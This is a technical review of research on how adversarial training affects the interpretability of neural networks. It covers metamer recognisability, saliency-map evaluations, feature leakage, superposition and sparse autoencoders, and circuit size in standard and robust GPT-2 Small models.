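Feather and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with two networks that identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip of speech. Each network first converts the sound wave into a cochleagram, a picture modelled on the inner ear that shows how the energy in each frequency band changes over time. Participants listened to the metamers and chose from 793 words, so guesses would almost never be right. Metamers from the late stages of the standard networks sounded like noise, and people rarely recognised the words.

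Feather and colleagues trained networks against two kinds of attack, one altering the sound wave and the other the cochleagram. Training against changes to the sound wave made metamers significantly more recognisable in four of five cases. Training against changes to the cochleagram helped in every case, and helped more. Random perturbations again did not match the benefit. The stage of processing at which the attack takes place therefore seems to matter, and the raw input may not be the best place for it. Even so, many late-stage metamers remained unrecognisable.

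### Recognisability and the degree of robustness

If robustness itself made metamers recognisable, more robust networks should have more recognisable ones. Feather and colleagues compared robust accuracy with human recognition of metamers from late stages:

| Networks compared | Number | Rank correlation (ρ) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, standard and robust | 26 | 0.73 | < 0.001 |
| Auditory, standard and robust | 17 | 0.63 | 0.004 |
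| Visual, adversarially trained only | 25 | 0.31 | 0.099 |

The correlation of 0.73 came mostly from adversarially trained networks having both higher robustness and more recognisable metamers than the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, which varied widely on both measures, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. With so few networks, this result doesn't rule out a moderate relation, but it gives no good reason to expect a more robust network to have more human-like features.

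Two variants of AlexNet, an older image classifier, were about equally robust to attacks, but people recognised one variant's metamers much more often, particularly those from intermediate stages. That variant blurs its activations slightly before reducing their resolution, which prevents false patterns from appearing. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds noise to their responses during training.

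Robustness and recognisable metamers don't necessarily occur together, because they concern different errors. A network that lacks robustness responds to changes that people don't notice, while one with unrecognisable metamers doesn't respond to some changes that people do notice. Adversarial training directly penalises only the first error, so it isn't obvious why it also reduces the second. Feather and colleagues concluded that something about the training procedure, rather than robustness as such, makes the metamers more recognisable.

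Part of the answer may be that adversarial training removes some of the insensitivities that are specific to one network. Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50, but recognised those of robust networks more often. Across all the stages tested, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised too.

Networks with more recognisable metamers were not more robust to ordinary image damage either. Across the 26 visual networks, metamer recognisability had a non-significant correlation of −0.16 with robustness on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. This suggests that the two claimed benefits of adversarial training are separate properties. It doesn't show that adversarial training fails to help with corruptions, because some of the networks were trained on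 very large datasets, which can also improve robustness.

Passing the metamer test is also weak evidence by itself. As Feather and colleagues pointed out, a model that copied its input would pass, because its metamers would be the original images.

### Radiologists' ratings of saliency maps

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) asked six radiologists to rate saliency maps made from the loss gradients of ResNet-50 networks. The networks detected diseases in chest X-rays, knee injuries in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, and lung tumours in computed tomography (CT) scans. For each type of scan, the radiologists independently rated maps for 100 randomly chosen images, from 0 if the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease to 5 if they pointed to it clearly and unambiguously.

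Han and colleagues compared a standard network with two adversarially trained ones, which differed in their batch normalisation. This common technique rescales a layer's activations using their mean and spread, and then applies a scale and a shift learned in training. In ordinary adversarial training, all images go through the same normalisation layers. With dual batch normalisation, unaltered images use one set of these layers and attacked images use another, but both share all the other weights. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

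$$\min_{\theta',\gamma,\gamma'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta',\gamma;\,x,y) + \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta',\gamma';\,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Here γ and γ′ are the parameters of the normalisation layers for unaltered and attacked images, and θ′ stands for the shared weights. The table gives the mean ratings, with standard deviations:

| Images | Standard network | Adversarial, single batch normalisation | Adversarial, dual batch normalisation |
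|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 ± 0.94 | 2.20 ± 1.33 | 2.69 ± 1.56 |
| MRI | 0.49 ± 0.74 | 0.74 ± 1.09 | 2.17 ± 1.57 |
| CT | 0.47 ± 0.73 | 2.32 ± 1.72 | 2.50 ± 1.74 |

The radiologists found the standard network's maps almost useless. Adversarial training improved the ratings considerably for X-rays and CT scans, but on MRI most of the improvement required dual batch normalisation. With a single set of normalisation layers, the knee maps often highlighted accompanying signs, such as fluid in the joint, instead of the injury. Even the best average rating, 2.69, lies between "doubtful moderate-degree correlation" (2) and "definite partial correlation" (3), and the large standard deviations mean many maps were rated much worse or much better than average.

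Han and colleagues also trained networks on X-rays with random noise to test whether any kind of altered training image would have the same effect. One radiologist rated these networks' maps at 1.14 for weak noise and 1.35 for strong noise, compared with 2.14 for adversarial training.

Dual batch normalisation also seemed to prevent the loss of accuracy from adversarial training. Han and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than one without it. Adversarial training with a single set of batch normalisation layers lowered the AUC on the smaller MRI and CT datasets, while the network with two sets did not differ significantly from the standard one. This doesn't show that they are equally accurate, because the main X-ray test had only 202 images and Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant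 only if its p-value was below 0.001. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the network with dual batch normalisation was slightly worse than the standard one at detecting some conditions, including an enlarged heart.

One set of layers provides the accuracy on unaltered images, and the other provides the resistance to attacks. A hospital that could not tell altered images from unaltered ones might therefore not get both benefits at once. Han and colleagues also left open whether the maps improve diagnosis. The ratings measure agreement with what radiologists already know about an image, and a map could match that knowledge even if the network reached its answer another way.

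### Removing the highlighted pixels

Researchers can test a saliency map's faithfulness without human judges by deleting the pixels it ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the network's accuracy should fall sharply. But accuracy can also fall because images with missing pixels look unlike the training data. In Remove and Retrain (ROAR), researchers therefore delete the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images before training a new network and measuring its accuracy. In Keep and Retrain (KAR), they delete the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so a good ranking should leave accuracy high.

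In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) applied both tests to small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with many different budgets. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the pixels, trained three new networks for each setting, and compared the results with those for a random ranking. Larger training budgets generally produced gradients with better scores, but the gradient's KAR score did not improve in this way for networks trained against L2 attacks. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gave a better ranking than the gradient alone.

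The scores rose as standard accuracy fell, again with the same exception. Adversarial training therefore makes gradients more informative but lowers accuracy, at least in these networks, which reached only 73.6% with ordinary training. L2 training was better at identifying important pixels, and L-infinity training was better at identifying unimportant ones. Kim and colleagues linked this difference to the sparser gradients that L-infinity training produces.

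Kim and colleagues also offered early evidence for the manifold account. They trained an image generator that compresses and reconstructs images, and used the distance between an image and its reconstruction to estimate the image's distance from the data manifold. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made for robust networks lay closer to the manifold than those made for standard networks, and training against stronger attacks brought them closer still. Kim and colleagues conjectured that a standard network's class boundary tilts along directions in which the data barely vary, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. This happened in a two-dimensional example and also happens in the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, but Kim and colleagues did not test the conjecture directly on image classifiers.

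Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made the comparison stricter. They kept either the top-ranked *k* per cent of pixels or the bottom-ranked *k* per cent, set the rest to zero, and trained new networks on each version. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

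A random ranking has an average DiffROAR of zero, and a negative value means that the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful than those with the largest. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, which groups ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes, DiffROAR was negative whenever *k* was below 40. Simpler networks had positive values on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but were mostly no better than a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST. Robust networks had positive values in most settings, and a larger training budget raised them further on all four datasets. On SVHN with *k* at 10, robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than standard ones.

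Retraining, however, measures whether the remaining pixels help a new network classify the images, and the original network may have relied on different pixels. Good scores therefore show that robust gradients mark informative parts of an image, but they are only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

### A dataset where the right answer is known

Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which pixels mattered. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other holds a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Both standard and robust networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern left almost all their predictions unchanged, so they relied on the digit.

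The robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, but the standard networks' gradients still highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues called this problem feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the deciding feature appears in other images. When they always put the digit at the top, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit.

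They proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the problem, where each input has ten values. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the label, and all the others are zero. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, they showed that there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large at all five of the first positions and zero at the last five. If gradient descent converges, it leads to a maximum-margin classifier. The gradient shows which positions can matter across inputs, but not which one determined the answer for a particular input.

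A short calculation suggests why adversarial training helps here. Suppose a classifier adds up the first five values, and an attacker may change each value by up to 0.35. The attacker can lower a score of 1 by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, which reverses the answer. A classifier that ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35 still answers correctly, because the four zeros can't leave that range and the deciding value stays at 0.65 or more. Its gradient at the zeros is zero, so there is no leakage. Shah and colleagues found that a network adversarially trained with this attack size highlighted only the deciding position. How adversarial training reduces leakage in image classifiers remains an open question.

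A standard network's gradient measures only local sensitivity, not what led to the prediction. Adversarial training brings the two closer together. This is probably the best evidence that the training makes gradients more faithful as well as clearer, but it comes from an artificial dataset of very simple images.

### Changing the gradient without changing the predictions

A more basic objection concerns any explanation based on the gradient of a class score. A classifier converts its scores $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

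$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function *g*(*x*) to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels in the softmax. With two classes, for example, scores of 3 and 1 give the first class a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 103 and 101. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of *g*, which can be any smooth function. One could therefore choose *g* so that every saliency map contained the outline of a panda, without changing the classifier's probabilities.

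This applies to gradients of single class scores, such as those in the original saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues. The loss gradient is unaffected because it depends on differences between scores. PGD, the gradient pictures of Tsipras and colleagues, and the maps rated by the radiologists all use the loss gradient. Shah and colleagues mainly used class scores, but they reached the same conclusions when they repeated their retraining tests with the loss gradient.

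Srinivas and Fleuret argued separately that two classifiers can behave almost identically but have very different loss gradients. Adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating wave, such as $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ for each pixel, hardly changes the loss, but it can change the gradient enormously if *m* is large. Adversarial training makes this harder, because a steep gradient allows small changes to the input to raise the loss, but it doesn't prevent someone from adding *g* to the class scores.

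If gradients can be arbitrary, why do they usually have structure? Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that a classifier's scores implicitly describe how probable an image is for each class, and that gradients look meaningful when this description is close to the true distribution of images. They tested this by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100. They added an objective that brought the description closer to the data in one network, an objective that pushed it away in another, and a penalty on gradient length in a third. Closer descriptions and shorter gradients both gave more readable maps, but lowered accuracy by 5.8 and 1.4 percentage points respectively. They conjectured that adversarial training works in a similar way, but did not test this.

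A further experiment used the maps to choose the least important pixels, replaced these with the image's average value, and measured how well a standard network still classified the images. The maps from the closer-description and short-gradient networks were better than the standard network's own gradients at identifying pixels that were unimportant to it. This is useful in practice, but it shows that a map can do well on such a test without coming from the network it is supposed to explain. Such a map may describe where the object is more than how a particular network reached its answer.

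### Robust features that are still the wrong ones

A saliency map can be recognisable and faithful and still show that a network relies on something it should not. Such features, called spurious, accompany the right answer in the training data but are not part of what defines it, like grass in photographs of cows. Core features, such as the shape of the cow, remain valid elsewhere. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argued that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, on data with separate core and spurious features. Training against L1 and L2 attacks increased this reliance (an L1 budget limits the total size of the changes). Training against L-infinity attacks did so only when the spurious features had a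 larger scale than the core ones.

A small example shows why the norm matters. Suppose that a core feature equals the number to be predicted, and that a spurious feature equals it too in the training data. Putting all the weight on the core feature or half on each gives the same prediction. The table shows how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can shift it:

| Weights (core, spurious) | L1 attack | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
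|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| (0, 0.5), spurious feature twice as large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Spreading the weight over both the core and the spurious feature reduces the damage from L1 and L2 attacks but not from L-infinity attacks. If the spurious feature is twice as large as the core one, a model can make the same prediction from the spurious feature alone with half the weight, so all three kinds of attack do less damage. Adversarial training rewards features that are hard for an attacker to change, whether or not they remain valid in a new setting.

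As a result, adversarial training can make a model less reliable when the spurious relationship changes, for example when the cows are on a beach. Moayeri and colleagues also found that spurious correlations can improve adversarial robustness as long as they persist in the test data. This contradicts the idea that models are vulnerable to attacks because they rely on such correlations. Their theoretical result concerns linear models, so experiments are needed to show how strongly it applies to deep image classifiers. The concern doesn't seem limited to linear models, since Santurkar and colleagues attributed the failures of their horse-and-zebra classifier to its reliance on backgrounds.

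Tests of recognisability can miss a network's reliance on the background, since people recognise grass as easily as they recognise cows. Readable features could still help to reveal this problem. If a map clearly shows that the network is using the background, someone can correct it, whereas a noisy map gives little indication of what is wrong.

### How far robust networks remain from human concepts

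Metamers and saliency maps start from a natural image. A harder test is to find which other images a network would confidently place in the same class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a preprint, defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all the images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. To sample from this set, the researchers started with random noise and changed the pixels to raise the class's probability until it passed the threshold.

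They then estimated how many dimensions the samples fill. One measure is the participation ratio, computed from the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, *d* is 10. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, the average results were:

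| Set of images | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Natural photographs of one class | about 10 |
| Class set of a standard network | about 3,060 |
| Class set of the most robust networks | about 250 |

The gap that remains for the most robust networks is larger than it appears from the figures, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each dimension allowed only two distinguishable values, 10 dimensions would give 1,024 combinations and 250 would give about 10⁷⁵.

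The samples mostly looked like noise. A network with 43% robust accuracy had no recognisable samples. One with 71% had a recognisable horse, dog and deer, all from classes with a participation ratio of 140 or less. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* interprets these as early signs of agreement with human perception. The researchers judged the samples by eye. Their result doesn't directly contradict the weak correlation found by Feather and colleagues, who matched activations to natural images and tested people.

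These results also need to be compared carefully with the convincing pictures that Santurkar and colleagues generated from robust classifiers, because those pictures started from blurry seeds that already had roughly the right colours and layout. Starting from random noise reveals images that such a procedure would rarely reach. However, the search stops as soon as the network is confident enough, so its samples keep much of the original noise if a small change is enough. The participation ratio therefore depends partly on where the search begins.

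The estimate for human concepts is also too narrow, because it measures only how photographs of a class vary. People would confidently recognise a cat in drawings, silhouettes and many other images that no photograph resembles, though they would hardly see one in the noise that standard networks and most robust ones confidently classify as cats.

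## Superposition, sparse features and circuits in robust networks

A network with readable gradients may still be hard to break down into components whose functions researchers can describe. One obstacle is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Interpretability researchers usually assume that a network represents a feature, such as "fur" or "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. ResNet-18 has to distinguish ImageNet's thousand classes using 512 numbers, so the class directions alone must overlap. Each unit then contributes to many features, so examining units one by one reveals little.

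### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units and must store three features. It can space their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If the features are present with strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the layer's activation is $h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + a_3v_3$. The network reads feature 1 by multiplying $h$ by $v_1$, which gives

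$$v_1^{\top}h = a_1 - \tfrac12 a_2 - \tfrac12 a_3$$

The last two terms are interference. When feature 1 is present alone, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the layer has stored the features without error. This works as long as features are sparse, meaning they rarely occur together.

An attacker can make these features occur together. Suppose the network treats feature 1 as present when its readout is above 0.5. Raising features 2 and 3 by 0.5 each lowers the readout from 1 to 0.5, although feature 1 hasn't changed. The most efficient L2 attack pushes along (−1, ½, ½), lowering feature 1 and raising the other two. It needs a change of length 0.41, compared with 0.5 if the features did not interfere.

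That saving is small, but interference from many features adds up. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of a hundred others, an attacker who is allowed to move every feature by 0.05 can shift that feature's readout by 0.05 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.55, eleven times as far as without interference. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same accumulation among the inputs of a linear model rather than among features inside a network.

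### Attacks that follow the interference

A classifier chooses the class with the largest readout, so an attacker needs to change which readout is largest. For example, a network can represent four features in two dimensions, with features 1 and 2 at right angles, feature 3 opposite feature 1, and feature 4 opposite feature 2. An input with feature strengths (1, 0.5, 0, 0) has readouts of 1, 0.5, −1 and −0.5, so the network chooses class 1. If the attacker raises feature 3 to 0.6, the readouts become 0.4, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.5, and the network chooses class 2, even though features 1 and 2 haven't changed and feature 1 is still the strongest.

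Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best attack of this kind for a linear network. Let $W_e$ be the matrix that maps the input to the layer, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ the directions of the original class and the target class. For a given L2 budget, the most damaging change is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

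The attack therefore changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$, including classes unrelated to either $k$ or $j$. This would make a perturbation look arbitrary to a person, even though it follows exactly from how the network arranges its features.

In one study, researchers trained small networks to find the class with the most evidence in an artificial input, after passing the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched those predicted by a formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The arrangement of features also determined whether an attack on one network fooled another. When input features were strongly correlated, differently initialised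 networks arranged their features almost identically and 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when input features were uncorrelated.

To test whether this holds in image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the classification. For each successful attack, they compared the change in class scores with the change predicted from the overlaps between class directions, excluding the original and target classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten. Two dimensions is an extreme restriction, and it cut standard accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%. Strong weight decay compressed the representation even without a narrow layer, and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

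Interference explains the form of attacks well in heavily compressed networks but rather poorly in lightly regularised ones, at least when only the class directions in the last layer are considered. Stevinson and colleagues claimed that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They also differed from Ilyas and colleagues, for whom the pattern in the data determines whether a feature is non-robust. In the superposition account, the same pattern can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the relevant class directions and fragile in one that doesn't. A network could then become robust by rearranging its features or by storing fewer of them. Stevinson and colleagues left the effect of adversarial training on this arrangement to future work.

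### Fewer features after adversarial training

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, a preprint from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied that effect in a toy network that Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022. The network compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

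Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. Its length is about 1 if the network stores the feature and about 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of the squared weights divided by 20 gives the number of features per dimension.

As features became rarer in the data, the network stored more of them and became more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped when the network arranged features in opposite pairs. When one feature in such a pair is present, the other's readout is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability, so this result alone doesn't isolate the effect of superposition.

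The comparison with adversarial training avoids that problem. Gorton and Lewis trained new networks on the same data with an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. The attacks had an L2 budget of a tenth of the input's length. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinarily trained ones. In one pair they examined closely, average interference between features was about half as large in the robust network. Their intuition was that ordinary training only has to keep interference low on average, while adversarial training has to keep it low for the worst combination of features. But the robust networks also resisted attacks better than their number of features would predict, so the way features are arranged seems to matter too.

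In a real network nobody knows the true features, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations *x* as a few active features from a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b), \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}z$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions in the dictionary, and *z* gives the strength of each. Training minimises $\|x - x'\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of *z* at zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the *k* largest entries of *z*.

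Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the ImageNet ResNet-18 networks that Salman and colleagues released. With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and wrote that they could think of no other change that would explain it. One fairly simple alternative is that a robust network's activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier for an SAE to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

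They also ran SAEs on attacked images. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack barely changed it. The increase under PGD fits their account, since an attack that works through interference should activate many features at once. However, attacked images also produce activations unlike those the SAE learned to describe, and that alone may make it use more features.

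### Which features a robust network drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), a single-author preprint by an independent researcher, connected these results with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. In Elimadi's account, adversarial training makes a network give up features that an attacker can destroy, so fewer features have to share the same dimensions and superposition falls as a by-product.

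Elimadi used the same toy network and first confirmed that robust versions dropped more features than standard ones at four levels of sparsity, which he chose because the effect was consistent there. With denser data both dropped most features, and with much sparser data both kept all of them. He then built a dataset with thirty robust features, which had values of up to 6, and seventy non-robust features, which had values of up to 0.2. The robust network dropped exactly the seventy non-robust features at every level of sparsity, while the standard network dropped none at the two highest levels.

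The experiment's design made this striking match likely. The attack budget was roughly 1 for these data, a tenth of the average input length. That is several times the largest value a weak feature can have, so an attacker could erase any weak feature or invent one. Chalasani and colleagues had already proved that, in single-layer classifiers, adversarial training shrinks the weights of features weaker than the budget. The toy network also reconstructs inputs and has no labels, so a "non-robust feature" here is just a weak one. Elimadi called this translation of the concept from classification an approximation. The experiment shows that the proposed chain of causes can occur, but not how often it does in trained image classifiers.

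Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on image classifiers and found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They ran an SAE on a layer, computed each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation, and converted the shares into a number of effective features:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

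Four features with equal shares of the activation give *F* = 4. If one feature has 97% and the other three have 1% each, *F* is about 1.2. Dividing *F* by the number of units in the layer gives the degree of superposition. In toy networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value.

They then trained networks of many sizes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with between two and ten classes and several attack budgets. With two classes, adversarial training raised the number of effective features by up to 100%. With ten classes, it often lowered the number, by up to 60%. Larger networks tended to gain features. Networks with only 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features and late layers gained up to four times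 as many. When Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width, the gain in the late layers disappeared.

Bereska and colleagues called the two outcomes scarcity and abundance. A network with too little capacity for its task has to give up features to become robust, while one with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks. This contradicts a general rule that robustness means less superposition, but it doesn't directly contradict the measurements by Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 had to separate a thousand classes and may have had too little capacity. The two groups also measured different things. *F* rises when a network spreads its activity more evenly over the features it already has, which may not change reconstruction error. Bereska and colleagues advised using *F* only for comparisons and reported patterns their explanation doesn't cover. In some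 networks, for example, a small attack budget increased the number of features and a larger one reduced it below the original level.

Elimadi's causal chain thus describes networks with little spare capacity. In networks with more spare capacity, adversarial training may still replace non-robust features with other features, which cannot be detected by counting features.

### A matched experiment on GPT-2 Small

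Fewer features would be useful if they made a network's computation easier to follow. A circuit is the part of a network's computation graph that suffices to reproduce a given behaviour. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), another preprint by the same independent researcher, compares circuits in standard and robust versions of GPT-2 Small. OpenAI released this language model in 2019, and its 124 million parameters make it tiny by current standards.

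All versions started from the same trained model and read the same billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text in the same order. One version continued with ordinary training. Six others minimised a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss under attack:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so Elimadi attacked the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model first converts each token. Elimadi used ten steps of PGD, which could move each token's embedding by up to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length, and set α to 0.2 or 0.5. The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any actual word, so this trains a model to resist small shifts in its internal input, which is different from resisting rewritten text.

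Comparing circuits fairly requires both models to perform the task equally well. The main task was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". All seven versions chose the right name in at least 99.4% of 1,000 prompts. Elimadi excluded two robust versions whose loss under a ten-step attack differed too much from their loss under a one-step attack, since they might have seemed robust only because an attack was weak. He chose the most robust of the other four. Attacks raised its loss by 0.362, compared with 1.642 for the standard model.

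He then trained SAEs with 12,288 features on one layer of each model, allowing an average of 32 active features per token:

| Measure | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction error | 1.160 | 1.129 |
| Features active during the name task | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Features that account for 90% of the attribution | 343 | 276 |

The reconstruction error fell by less than 3%, but the number of active features fell by 26%. Retraining the SAEs with two other random seeds gave similar counts. The attribution was no more concentrated in the robust model. Its 276 features are 23% of its active features, compared with 21% for the standard model, so it needs fewer features only because fewer are active. A check without SAEs was consistent with this, as a few directions accounted for a larger share of the variance in the robust model's activations.

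To find the circuit, Elimadi treated the model's attention heads and other processing blocks as 156 nodes with 32,491 edges between them. An algorithm estimated from gradients how much each edge contributes to the task and ranked the edges. He kept the top *k* edges as they were and gave every other edge the value it would have if the two names in the sentence were swapped. If *Y* is the difference between the scores of the right and the wrong name, the faithfulness of the circuit is

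$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{original}) - Y(\text{swapped})}$$

It is 1 if the circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour and 0 if it does no better than the swapped sentence. Elimadi also repeated the comparison with a pair of models that had continued training on FineWeb, a different collection of web text. The table shows the smallest circuit he tested that reached each level of faithfulness:

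| Model and training text | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, OpenWebText | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust, OpenWebText | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Standard, FineWeb | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Robust, FineWeb | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At 90% faithfulness the robust model needed a quarter as many edges as the standard one, and at 95% an eighth as many, but at 70% it needed more. Elimadi concluded that simpler representations don't always mean smaller circuits, and that the advantage depends on how much of the behaviour one wants to explain. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust models. The disadvantage at 70% looks less dependable, because on FineWeb the robust model needed fewer edges at that level.

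### How much the circuit result shows

The fourfold and eightfold differences are less solid than they look. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so a result of 1,000 means that a circuit of 512 edges was not enough and one of 1,000 was. The underlying faithfulness values for the main pair show a closer race:

| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
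| Standard | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With 1,000 edges, the models differ in faithfulness by only four percentage points. The standard model's curve is so flat after that point that a small difference in faithfulness corresponds to thousands of edges. The robust model's curve passes 95% at 2,000 edges, falls to 92% at 4,000, and stays above 95% only from 8,000. Its advantage is therefore eightfold when measured by the edges needed to first reach 95%, but only twofold when measured by the edges needed to stay above it.

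Elimadi measured these values on a single set of 200 prompts and trained each version only once. He compared all the robust models on OpenWebText with the same standard model, so their agreement with each other can't rule out that this standard model happened to have an unusually large circuit. The FineWeb pair includes the only other standard model and shows the same pattern, which makes that explanation less likely.

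Adversarial training made the model worse at a second task. Given a sentence about something that lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. Elimadi's score is the probability that the model gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the others. The score fell from 0.671 in the standard model to 0.442 in the robust one, and across the six robust models it generally fell as robustness increased. The robust model again used fewer SAE features (360 against 563) and needed fewer edges for 95% faithfulness (2,000 against 8,000), but this may be because it did the task less well. Elimadi therefore left the task out of his main claim.

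This casts some doubt on the name task as well. Both models rank the right name first almost every time, but they may not be equally confident, and the faithfulness measure compares each circuit only with its own model. The extra edges that the standard model needs to go from 90% to 95% faithfulness might be redundant, or they might include weak contributions that help on harder sentences. One well-matched task in one small model can show that adversarial training sometimes produces more compact circuits. Testing whether it usually does would require several training runs of each kind and harder tasks on which the models perform equally well but not perfectly.

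### Adversarial training as an interpretability tool

In 2023, before any of these experiments, Stephen Casper, who researches adversarial attacks and interpretability, argued for using adversarial training to understand networks. He cited the clearer feature visualisations of Engstrom and colleagues. Like Ilyas and colleagues, he concluded that changing how networks are trained may achieve more than inspecting standard networks after training.

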